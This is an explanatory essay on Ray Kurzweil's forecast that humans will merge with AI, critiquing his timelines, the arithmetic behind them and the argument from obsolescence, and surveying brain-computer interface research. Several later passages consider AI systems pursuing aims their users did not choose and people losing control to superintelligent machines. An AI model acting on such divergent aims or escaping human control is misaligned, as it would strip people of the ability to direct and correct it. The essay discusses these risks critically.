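# Ray Kurzweil and the transhumanist case for merging with AI to avoid human obsolescence

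## What does Kurzweil mean by merging with AI?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor, AI researcher and forecaster who predicts that people will join their brains to artificial intelligence over the next two decades, and that this will keep them from becoming obsolete. He made the forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and updated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). After graduating from MIT in 1970, he built a machine that read printed text aloud in any font, and later built music synthesizers (MIT SHASS, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, 2025). He is a researcher at Google and also advises Subsense, a company that aims to link brains to computers (Oreskovic, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026).

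Kurzweil's position belongs to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of body and mind. He envisions people merging with AI through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. It would connect to the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which supports language, planning and abstract thought. Nanobots would make the connection. These hypothetical robots would be small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, its finest blood vessels, and would exchange signals with neurons.

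The merging Kurzweil forecasts would join a human brain to AI so closely that the two work as one mind. Consulting a chatbot, even all day, does not count as merging. Kurzweil made this distinction in an October 2024 conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, which the website LifeArchitect.ai transcribes in *Ray Kurzweil*. He said that a language model still feels like somebody else, and that looking up a fact takes five or ten seconds, while a remembered fact comes to mind immediately. After merging, the AI's answers would arrive the way memories do, and nobody could tell which part of the mind had produced them.

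Kurzweil doesn't always define merging so strictly. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013) he already counted smartphones as "brain extenders", and in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he described putting language inside machines as "a way of us expanding who we are". This looser sense fits anyone with a phone or even a notebook. It makes the forecast sound half fulfilled, though only merging in the strict sense is hard to achieve.

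### The six epochs

Kurzweil places the merger in a six-epoch history of the universe, in which each epoch builds on the information processing of the one before. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the authorised online text of the first chapter of his 2005 book, describes the sequence. The first epoch is that of atoms and molecules, whose structures hold information. The second is life, which stores information in DNA, and the third is brains, which let animals recognise patterns and eventually let people model the world in their heads. The fourth, technology, is the present one. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its technology, and in the sixth, this merged intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns ordinary matter into material for computing.

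Kurzweil expects the fifth epoch to combine strengths that brains and machines now have separately. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections working at once, which makes it good at recognizing subtle patterns and imagining how things could be different. A computer recalls billions of facts exactly and can pass what it has learned to another computer at high speed, while people have to explain themselves in words. Computers also have faster components. Kurzweil puts neural processing at several hundred cycles a second and digital electronics at several billion, a ratio of roughly ten million to one. This doesn't mean a computer thinks ten million times faster, because the ratio compares single components and a brain makes up much of the difference by running so many in parallel. His argument depends more on computers continuing to improve while the speed of neurons and the size of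 skulls stay fixed.

### How the connection would work

Kurzweil expects AI to pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with a machine and with people cannot tell which is which. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they made much harder than the usual ones. He uses "human level" to mean that a machine can match even the best humans at whatever they can do. In his schedule, AI must reach this level before people can merge with it, because he is counting on superhuman AI to help engineer the interfaces.

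Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s nanobots, billions of them in his 2005 account, would enter the bloodstream, reach the brain through the capillaries without anyone opening the skull, and work alongside the neurons. They would link the brain wirelessly to the cloud, meaning computers in remote data centres. Kurzweil has described the nanobots inconsistently. In 2013 he said they would be the size of blood cells, and in his 2025 lecture at MIT he said the size of molecules. Miles, in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, reports a version made from strands of DNA. A red blood cell is thousands of times wider than a small molecule, so these are different machines, and engineers would face different problems in powering them and getting a signal out.

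The link would run to the top layers of the neocortex. In an interview excerpted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Kurzweil called this the most important use of medical nanorobots, ahead of strengthening the immune system. He would connect to the top layers because of his theory of the neocortex, which he sketched in 2010 at the H+ Summit, a transhumanist conference. In the transcript, diyhpl.us' *Ray Kurzweil*, he describes a nested hierarchy of pattern recognisers. A group of symbols makes up an idea, the idea gets its own symbol, and that symbol becomes part of a larger pattern. In reading, strokes make up letters and letters make up words, and a reader notices irony only much higher in the hierarchy. He estimates that a person has about 300 million of these recognisers, with no room in the skull for more. Artificial layers in the cloud would take the output of the highest biological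 layers and find patterns in it that are too abstract for a brain to represent. A person could also borrow capacity briefly. CRN's *Need More Brainpower?* quotes Kurzweil on calling up a billion modules for a few seconds to think a deeper thought.

Kurzweil's evidence that extra neocortex brings new kinds of thinking comes from evolution. *Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, a transcript of his 2014 TED talk, begins 200 million years ago with rodent-like mammals whose neocortex was the size of a postage stamp. That was enough for them to invent new behaviours, while other animals had only fixed routines. He credits the last big enlargement, in *Homo sapiens*, with language and technology. The cloud would be the next enlargement. The analogy is suggestive, but the cortex that evolution enlarged develops together with the rest of the brain throughout childhood. Nobody knows what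 an adult cortex would do with layers that engineers attach from outside.

After that, the biological part stays as it is while the artificial part improves with computers. Kurzweil expects the artificial part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time people can connect, and intelligence to have grown about a millionfold by 2045. By those figures, nearly all of the merged mind would run on machines.

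### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases the dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps to build the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the old ones. Cheaper computing also attracts more investment, so in the 2005 account the rate of growth itself rises. Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking, describes one part of a longer trend that began with electromechanical relays and continued through vacuum tubes and single transistors. In *Ray Kurzweil*, he says computing per dollar increased 75 quadrillion-fold between 1939 and 2024, which is about 56 doublings, or one every eighteen months. He puts the recent pace at one every sixteen months.

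This is a trend he extrapolates, not a law of physics. It has lasted a long time and survived several changes of hardware, which is some reason to expect it to continue. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) objects that the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends. Kurzweil answered this kind of objection in 2005, in a Q&A he wrote for the website of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He granted that single projects are unpredictable but argued that overall progress is smooth, just as physicists can predict how a gas behaves without knowing the path of any molecule. That argument works well for computing per dollar, which many firms are trying to improve in different ways. It works much less well for nanobots in the brain, which look a lot like the kind of single project he calls unpredictable.

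Even for computing, cheaper hardware alone would not produce Kurzweil's millionfold gain by 2045. The 192 months from 2029 to 2045 allow twelve doublings at sixteen months each, so a dollar would buy about 4,000 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2029 (2¹² is 4,096). That falls short of a millionfold gain by a factor of about 250. A millionfold gain takes twenty doublings (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or nearly twenty-seven years, and would arrive in the mid-2050s.

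Better software could close the gap. Kurzweil multiplies the gain in hardware by the gain in software, and he holds that the two have improved equally fast. If they continue to do so, the total gain by 2045 will be 4,096 times 4,096, or nearly 17 million, far more than he needs. Software that doubled in efficiency every two years would be enough. Kurzweil (2007) offered chess as his measured example. Deep Fritz, running on a few PCs, had one per cent of the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but played as well. That is a hundredfold gain in about ten years, well above what doubling every two years would give, though chess is a single game with fixed rules.

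More spending would also help, since sixteen times the money and sixteen times the software efficiency would together give a 256-fold increase. Kurzweil also starts from a larger base, because he expects the artificial part to be thousands of times larger than the brain when the link opens. Growing from one thousand to one million times the brain's size takes only ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years. If the link opened around the end of 2031 with the first thousandfold capacity already in place, cheaper hardware alone could bring it to a million by 2045.

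All these calculations measure computation. Nobody has a unit of intelligence that could show one mind to be a million times as intelligent as another, and Kurzweil concedes in the Kurzweil Library's chapter that computer capacity enables intelligence but doesn't alone determine it. The figure makes most sense as a forecast of how much computing power a person could draw on.

### What moved between 2005 and 2024

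In 1999, Kurzweil first predicted human-level AI for 2029. He repeated the date in both books and still held to it in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report. By his account, most of the experts at a Stanford conference around 2000 expected it to take a hundred years. Opinion has since shifted toward his date, and some now expect human-level AI even sooner. He has also kept 2045 as his date for the Singularity, telling Science Friday in *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that he was "sticking with that prediction".

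Kurzweil has pushed back his date for nanobots in the brain. According to TED's summary of his talk *The accelerating power of technology* (2005), they would be "operating your consciousness" by the 2020s. In the 2007 talk, he expected them to be inside the brain by 2029, expanding memory and thought. By 2013 he had moved the date to the 2030s, which is still his prediction. *The hierarchy in your brain* (2014), a report on his TED talk, gives his estimate as twenty years away. He also moved his date for a related technology, building objects atom by atom, from the 2020s in his 2005 answers to roughly the 2030s in the newer book.

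Slower growth in computing probably explains part of this. In 2005 Kurzweil said the power of information technology was doubling about every year. At that rate, computing per dollar would have grown about 262,000-fold from 2005 to 2023. In 2024 he reported an 11,200-fold increase for that period, which fits a doubling every sixteen months almost exactly. His 2007 prediction of when nanobots would arrive assumed a billionfold rise in capability by 2029. If capability means computing per dollar, doubling every sixteen months would produce only about a 90,000-fold rise.

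One possible reason 2045 didn't slip as well is that less now has to happen by then. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He now forecasts a millionfold gain in intelligence for people who merge with AI. Even if everyone merged, the total would be about a thousandth of the earlier figure.

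### The Singularity and the intelligence explosion

Kurzweil has also changed what he means by "the Singularity". In his 2005 answers, he called the merger of people with their technology "just the precursor". The Singularity itself would come when machine intelligence, redesigning itself in ever shorter cycles, drove technical progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In his 2024 book, he uses the term for the merger itself, in which people will expand their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." He borrows the term from the physics of black holes as a metaphor for a change that present-day minds cannot see past, and does not predict that anything will become infinite.

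Others use "singularity" for a process that need not involve human brains. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would build a better machine, which would build a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, described a similar runaway process in 1993 and called it the technological singularity. Kurzweil quotes both men in the 2005 chapter and accepts that machines will improve themselves. But when Diamandis asked him in 2024 whether self-improving AI would bring an abrupt takeoff, he answered "No" and predicted an exponential climb that keeps getting faster. In his account, unlike Good's, people are part of the growing intelligence.

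Even Kurzweil's associates conflate his Singularity with an intelligence explosion. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, from Diamandis's Metatrends newsletter, describes a feedback loop of recursive self-improvement and says Kurzweil calls this the Singularity. The difference matters in practice because an intelligence explosion could happen without the merger. It requires only machines that are good at building machines, while Kurzweil's Singularity also requires a working connection to the human neocortex.

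## Why would merging keep people from becoming obsolete?

Kurzweil doesn't expect unaided people to keep up with AI. He still thinks they can avoid obsolescence, the condition in which machines do everything people do, and do it better, so that nobody needs human work or judgment any more. They would avoid it because the machines would be part of them. Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book that "rather than AI being a competitor, it will become an extension of ourselves". In steps, the argument is:

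1. AI will surpass unaided people at every task.
2. People can join their brains to AI so closely that the two work as one mind.
3. Anything that works as one mind with a person is part of that person.
4. So whatever the AI part achieves, the person achieves.

*AI as IA* (2025), a work on using AI to enhance the human intellect, attributes reasoning like Kurzweil's to Elon Musk. The argument, which it calls standard, is that progress in AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it.

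The argument depends mostly on the claim that closely joined AI is part of the person. Better engineering can't establish this claim, because it is about who a thought belongs to. Kurzweil supports it with the example of the smartphone. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, which *Ray Kurzweil* also transcribes, he told the audience that almost everyone in the room had a phone that extended their brain. He said that they now have to remember to bring it, but that by the 2030s the extension would be inside them.

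The analogy works well for deciding who gets credit. If someone crosses a strange city using a map on their phone, few people would insist that the phone found the way. But that person also chose where to go, and the phone did one small job within their plan. An AI that surpasses people at every task would be better at making the plan too. Extending a person's abilities also doesn't always preserve their role. A smartphone makes a travel agent better at the job, but it also lets customers book their own flights.

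Kurzweil also overstates how much it matters that nobody could tell which part of the mind had produced an answer. Songwriters sometimes write down a tune they heard years earlier and sincerely believe they made it up. Kurzweil could reply that the tune came from another person, while nobody else would have a claim to what the AI layer thinks. That reply holds only if neither the layer nor the company running it has aims apart from the person's.

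### The questions in Barcelona

After the talk, the moderator asked Kurzweil why he was so sure that people would merge with AI and remain in control, when others feared a hostile superintelligence. Kurzweil said he wasn't totally optimistic, and that superpowers could use the technology to control people. But he said people had always worried about new technologies, which had turned out well overall, and that life expectancy had risen from 35 in 1800 to almost 80. He added that language models were making things up less often. When the moderator asked again about losing control, Kurzweil said that as people create more problems, they also get more powerful ways to deal with them.

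Kurzweil didn't appeal to merging in either answer. Longer lives show that earlier technologies did a great deal of good, but none could make plans against its users. A model that invents fewer facts is more reliable, but it can still pursue an aim that its users didn't choose.

Kurzweil brought up merging when he answered the last question, about what people would do with their much longer lives if AI did their work. He objected to treating people and AI as two parties with separate abilities. AI comes from within humanity, he said, and people who merge with it will be much better at language, art and music. But he didn't say what would be left for them to do. A composer who had merged with AI might write superb music, but listeners would have no practical need for it if software alone could write music just as good.

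### Who else wants to merge, and why

Kurzweil presents merging mainly as desirable, a way to think thoughts that no brain can manage now. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a more defensive case in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge". The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* quotes his argument that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better to have everyone on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

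Altman used the word "merge" loosely, counting both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. Friendship wouldn't make the chatbot's abilities the person's own, so it doesn't support Kurzweil's argument. It might still reduce conflict, which was Altman's main concern.

Altman later made merging sound optional. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects some people to "plug in" while many others go on living much as before. He thinks they will find new things to do, partly because people care about other people in a way they don't care about machines. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) contrasts that statement with the 2017 post and interprets it as an attempt to calm people alarmed by layoffs. Torres adds that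 Altman has said whole classes of jobs will disappear, and argues that his idea of a full merge, uploading minds to the cloud, would itself replace human beings with a different species.

Whatever Altman's motive, a tool stays separate from its user. If good tools are enough to keep people relevant, nobody needs to merge in Kurzweil's sense. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which explains why the company is funding Altman's brain-interface startup, is also ambiguous about whether people would merge with AI or use it as a tool. It describes brain-computer interfaces as a "human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI", and "interact" implies that the AI stays separate from the user.

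Musk's case is the most openly defensive. In 2017 he told the blog Wait But Why that he had once thought nobody should build superintelligent AI, but his warnings had no effect, so he founded Neuralink, his brain-implant company, to find a way to live with it. People communicate with computers very slowly, especially when they type with two thumbs. If that doesn't change, he argued, AI will develop separately from people, become vastly more intelligent than they are, and may have goals that conflict with theirs. With a fast enough connection, AI would become another layer of the mind and feel like part of the person. Those who didn't merge would be left "like a house cat", which he added would be a good outcome.

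Musk also had a political reason for merging. If billions of people were each joined to their own AI, they would decide the future together, and no single person or machine could easily dominate the rest. This usefully extends Kurzweil's argument to who holds power, as well as who gets the credit for AI's achievements. Musk admitted that merging wouldn't solve every problem and claimed only that it was a step in the right direction. He still gives this reason. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Neuralink's goal is "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". In the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*, he says such a symbiosis could lead to AI that is "better for humanity".

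*I love those who do not know how to live*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a similar case for humanity as a whole. According to the essay, it is hard to imagine people keeping their collective grasp on the world without new technologies, including a faster "fusion of man and machine".

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who wrote about these questions in the 1980s and 1990s, was content for people to become obsolete. He envisioned robots taking over the work and people retiring comfortably on what the robots produce, until the machines eventually succeed them. Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's "mind children", and he accepted the succession much as parents accept that their children will outlive them.

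In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described four possible outcomes for people in a world with superhuman AI. They could die out (extinction), live apart from the machines (isolation), live among them as lesser beings (inferiority), or become superintelligent themselves (integration). He thought isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. He also thought inferiority might be unworkable, because the machines would run so much faster, and that it could make human lives less significant. Inferiority would be more attractive to him if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, much like Moravec's retirement, but he still preferred to be their peer.

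That left integration. Chalmers thought people who wanted to match the speed and capacity of machines would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely in the long run. Kurzweil's plan keeps the brain and adds to it, but if Chalmers is right, people who stopped there would eventually fall behind the machines.

### What would the human part contribute?

Chalmers's conclusion suggests an objection that the biological part of a merged mind would be redundant. Even at the low end of Kurzweil's figures, where the artificial part is 1,000 times as large as the biological part, biology supplies only about 0.1% of the total capacity. At a millionfold, it supplies about 0.0001%. An AI with the same hardware and no brain would have about 99.9% of the merged mind's capacity in the first case and practically all of it in the second.

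A small part of a merged mind can matter if it does something the rest can't. But Kurzweil starts from the premise that AI will surpass unaided people at every task, including the imagination and subtle pattern recognition that brains are good at now. So he can't also say that the merged mind needs the brain for a special skill.

The brain could even slow the artificial part down. Suppose 1% of the steps in a task must pass through the biological brain at its usual speed, and the artificial part does the other 99% a thousand times as fast. The task then takes 0.01 + 0.99/1,000, or about 0.011, of the time an unaided person would need, so the merged person is about 91 times as fast. If the artificial part becomes a million times as fast, the merged person's speed rises only to just under 100 times that of an unaided person. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. An AI working alone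 wouldn't face it. The merged person could get around it by sending less of the work through the brain, but then the brain would contribute even less.

So an employer who wanted only the finished work would have good reason to choose the AI without the person. Merging would make people far more capable, but employers might still not want their labour.

The best reply is that the human part could set the goals without supplying much of the capacity. Musk told Wait But Why that the AI layer would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotions and drives. Hunger and loneliness take little intelligence, yet people put a great deal of thought into getting food and company. In the same way, a biological brain with only 0.1% of the capacity could still set the goals for the rest.

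The comparison is good, but it also shows what could go wrong. The cortex often overrules the drives. People diet, and they use contraception, which defeats the evolutionary purpose of sexual desire. The cortex and the limbic system also evolved together and die together, so both depend on the body's survival. Engineers would train the AI part separately and attach it later, so they would have to make sure it served the person's goals.

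Musk now doubts that people can stay in charge of AI that is far more intelligent than they are. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if people had 1% of the combined intelligence, it was hard to imagine them being in charge of AI. If silicon held a million times more intelligence than biology, he said, it would be "foolish to assume" that there was any way to keep control. He repeated the point in a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed by Cockatoo, comparing people to chimpanzees. He had earlier argued in Axios' *Elon Musk* that people must merge with AI, using a similar comparison to apes, which people have confined to zoos and small patches of jungle. In both 2026 interviews he put his hope in giving AI good values.

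He was talking about people and AI as separate parties, and Kurzweil could answer that the parts of one mind don't compete to be in charge. But the biological part of a merged mind would have an even smaller share than the 1% that worries Musk. It would be safe from domination only if the artificial part had no aims that conflicted with its own.

This makes the argument depend on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A person can also set goals for an AI in a data centre, and if that AI reliably serves those goals, people can stay in charge without putting anything in their brains. If it doesn't, connecting it to the brain could make matters worse, because people might mistake its aims for their own. Merging would help most with an AI that mostly does what people want but needs frequent correction. A faster connection would let people correct it more often,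 and added layers of neocortex might help them understand what it was doing. This is a reasonable case for merging as an aid to control, but it doesn't show that people would need to merge to stay in control, or that merging would be enough.

### The years before the connection

Even if merging worked as Kurzweil hopes, it might come too late. He predicts that AI will match or beat the best people at everything by 2029, but that people won't be able to connect their brains to it until some time in the 2030s. They would therefore spend one to ten years alongside machines that match or outdo them at every task, without being able to merge. The gap arose when Kurzweil postponed his date for the nanobots that would make the connection but kept his date for AI.

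Kurzweil can't easily close the gap between the arrival of superhuman AI and people merging with it, since he is counting on that AI to help engineer the interface. He addresses the danger in one sentence of his book, writing that during the transition "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". A critic would ask him to show that this is true.

In 2017 Musk told Wait But Why that he didn't want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of brain-computer interfaces. He thought people without disabilities could be using one in eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. In April 2026 Neuralink was still running clinical trials. Musk also told Patel that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, which would be 2031 or 2032.

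Chalmers suggested two ways people might avoid being left behind. They could enhance their own brains first and create superhuman AI that way, though this would reverse Kurzweil's order. Or they could design the AI to value enhancing people, so that it would help them catch up. The second approach fits Kurzweil's schedule, but people would have to solve the alignment problem before merging.

Law and ownership might protect people in the meantime. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) predicts that people will eventually have only two economically viable roles, as owners of intelligent machines or as people with enhanced minds. Ownership could therefore support owners until enhancement arrives. For everyone else, Kurzweil relies on new jobs and public support. According to the Cato Institute's 2025 review of his book, he cites a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate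 63% of working time in developed economies. He thinks half of that could happen by 2030 if firms adopt AI quickly. He expects the wealth that AI creates to pay for a stronger safety net, but recognises that this won't replace the sense of purpose people get from work.

Income wouldn't necessarily keep people in charge, either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which people live well on investments, redistribution or a basic income while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In that future, markets increasingly serve the machines' activities, and people gradually lose the ability to direct resources toward what they want. If that happened before the interface was ready, people might be unable to direct the research and money needed to finish it.

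Legal protection also depends on governments wanting to provide it. The Cato reviewer shares much of Kurzweil's enthusiasm for unrestricted innovation but worries that his attitude is naive, because governments could use AI to watch and censor their citizens. In Barcelona, Kurzweil acknowledged a similar danger from superpowers that want to control people.

A sceptic could also argue that if law and ownership can keep people secure beside superhuman machines for ten years, perhaps they can do so indefinitely, and people don't need to merge to be safe. If they can't protect people for that long, merging comes too late. Kurzweil's best answer is that these protections might weaken slowly, as they do in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and last ten years but not fifty. Merging could then arrive in time and still be necessary. But this answer becomes less convincing with every year that the interface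 falls further behind AI.

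## How far has the technology for merging come?

By late 2026, brain-computer interfaces let some paralysed people type, move a cursor and speak through a computer. These devices read signals mainly from the parts of the brain that control movement. Kurzweil's merger would need an interface that reads abstract thought, writes answers from the cloud into the neocortex, and improves a healthy person's thinking. Engineers can read attempted movements well and produce crude sensations, but nobody has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's reasoning.

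### From electrodes to words

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. It had left him paralysed and barely able to speak. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Wires run from the electrodes through his skin to a cart of computers at his home.

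When he tries to speak, neurons near the electrodes fire, and each firing causes a brief dip in voltage. Fifty times a second, a computer counts these dips and measures the signal strength at every electrode. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the measurements into probabilities for the 39 basic sounds of American English. Language models then find the most likely sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read it aloud. To move a cursor, he imagines moving his hand, and a second decoder converts the neural activity into the cursor's speed and direction.

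The researchers trained the speech network on recordings for which they knew what he was trying to say, because he either was repeating a sentence from a screen or had confirmed the computer's version. When the network gets the sounds wrong, the language models still produce real English words. For example, one sentence he marked as incorrect included "get access to the premium waters for the anna doll".

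He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, about nine times his speed with a head-controlled mouse. The computer got 53% of his sentences exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and he rated 26% as mostly correct. When he repeated sentences from a screen in tests, accuracy exceeded 99% if he voiced them, at about 31 words a minute. It was 96.5% if he mouthed them silently, at about 50 words a minute, though a newer decoder later reached 99.2% in this kind of test. The signals stayed fairly stable throughout. This is strong evidence that an implant can be useful for years, but it comes from one person, who needs carers to connect him each day.

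Other groups read attempted hand movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people who typed by trying to move their fingers on an imaginary keyboard. The faster one reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong.

### Neuralink's trials

Neuralink's wireless implant sits in the skull, and a robot inserts its fine electrode threads into the motor cortex. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported 21 participants in January 2026. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reported that the company had worked with more than 30 by late November. The "roughly a dozen" that Oreskovic gave in September was therefore already out of date.

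Tesla North reports that one Neuralink participant controlled a cursor at over 10 bits a second in his first week, while able-bodied people using a mouse typically manage 8 to 10. This measure combines speed and accuracy in selecting targets on a screen. Participants with ALS have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. These figures come from Neuralink and describe its successes, so they don't show what a typical recipient can expect. PYMNTS reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Sends Human Trial Data for Peer Review* (2025) that the company has sent a paper on three patients to the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

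Most of the electrodes in Neuralink's first two human implants were not working. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15% worked in the first patient, and about 400 of 1,024 in the second. The first patient could still use a computer because moving a cursor takes few signals, but layers of artificial neocortex would need far more.

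In November 2026, US regulators allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial of its implant in people with ALS. Pivotal trials are the late-stage trials that companies use to seek approval for sale. Silverman notes that the implant is still investigational and that Neuralink hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last.

### How safe are the implants?

Neuralink says it has had no serious device-related adverse events, according to a wire report carried by Radio USA. Surgeons can implant another device, the Stentrode, without opening the skull by threading it through the jugular vein into one of the brain's largest veins, beside the motor cortex. *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that four patients had no serious device-related adverse events in up to a year of follow-up. The Stentrode is the closest working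 device to Kurzweil's idea of reaching the brain through the blood, but it has only 16 electrodes and does not enter the capillaries.

These records are encouraging but short. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews complications that include neurological injury, wound problems and the loss of abilities that participants had come to rely on. The study groups are small and sometimes share participants, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu concludes that doctors shouldn't treat any type of implanted BCI as generally safe. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty in return for being able to speak, but a healthy person who can already talk to an AI by phone has much less reason to accept it.

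### Writing to the brain and improving it

The most successful devices that send signals into the nervous system are cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve and have given hundreds of thousands of deaf people a sense of sound. Stimulating the cortex is more experimental. In 2021 Flesher and colleagues stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain while he controlled a robotic arm, and the artificial sense of touch roughly halved the time he took on gripping tasks. The same year, Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex saw points of light and could recognise some letters. Neuralink also plans a vision implant. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists the human trial as upcoming and describes a first implant in a blind cat.

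In 2018, Hampson and colleagues came closest to improving thinking with an implant. They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a structure that helps to form memories, and stimulated it with patterns modelled on each patient's own brain activity during successful remembering. Scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. The patients had a brain disorder and the task was remembering pictures, so the result doesn't show that an implant would help a healthy person reason. Many studies have tried stimulating healthy volunteers' brains through the scalp, with small and inconsistent effects.

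The implant in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, only carries signals out of his brain. He sees the result on a screen, as any other computer user does. Journalists sometimes describe today's implants as if the merger with AI had already begun. Vance, for example, writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

### Interfaces without brain surgery

Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense in September 2026. The company wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, a cap containing magnetic coils would control them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic reports that Subsense has raised $27 million and is testing parts of the technology, including in mice. The cap it showed at the announcement was a nonfunctional mock-up.

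Kurzweil has long wanted something like this. Subsense (2026) quotes his 2003 statement that nanobots would be "a significant improvement over the idea of surgically installed neural implants". But the cap would do the steering and sensing for Subsense's particles, so they are not nanobots in his sense. Kurzweil advises the company on its long-term direction, which suggests he finds the method promising but is not evidence that it works in people.

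Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, has much more money. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million in funding. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, using ultrasound to send and receive signals. One of its founders, Mikhail Shapiro, had already engineered proteins that make living cells show up on ultrasound. Getting such proteins into human neurons would probably require gene therapy, which has its own risks. At its launch, the company presented a research programme but no results in humans.

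Another company, Aleph, has used ultrasound to map blood vessels in a living person's brain through the intact skull. Its *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that a general-purpose interface must see much more of the brain than implants do, because a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph is promoting its own approach, but it is right about the coverage. However, its method would infer neural activity from blood flow, which changes a second or more after neurons fire, so it would be too slow for a link meant to feel like remembering.

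### Would a faster connection help?

Musk argued for BCIs on the grounds that people communicate with computers too slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister suggest that people themselves cause much of the delay. They estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute at five characters a word, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

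By the same arithmetic, the man in the study by Card and colleagues communicated at about 4.7 bits a second. Neuralink's target for speech is 140 words a minute, or about 11.7 bits a second. Reaching it would be wonderful for someone who can't speak, but it would only let them communicate as fast as people who can. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the speed record by orders of magnitude. The best cursor result in a 2017 Stanford study was 3.7 bits a second, so Neuralink's 10 is still less than three times as fast. Better hardware may not help much. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits a second for its implant on its *Clinical Study* page, but this benchmark measures how much information the device can collect, and a person would still have to decide what to say.

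Kurzweil has a good reply, since he wants to connect artificial layers directly to the brain rather than help people dictate to the cloud faster. The 10-bit figure measures finished choices, such as which key to press, and leaves out the brain activity that produces them. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the brain's two halves, and the signals they carry never have to become words or keystrokes. If artificial layers connected to the brain at that level, typing speed would be a poor guide to how much information they could exchange with it.

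But some of Zheng and Meister's evidence concerns memorisation rather than output. A shuffled deck of cards holds about 226 bits of information, and the fastest memoriser they cite learned one in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. If deliberate thought is also this slow, the person could consciously follow very little of the work the cloud layers did. The estimate doesn't rule out a merged mind, but it makes it harder to see how the human part would direct one.

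### Can engineers read another person's ideas?

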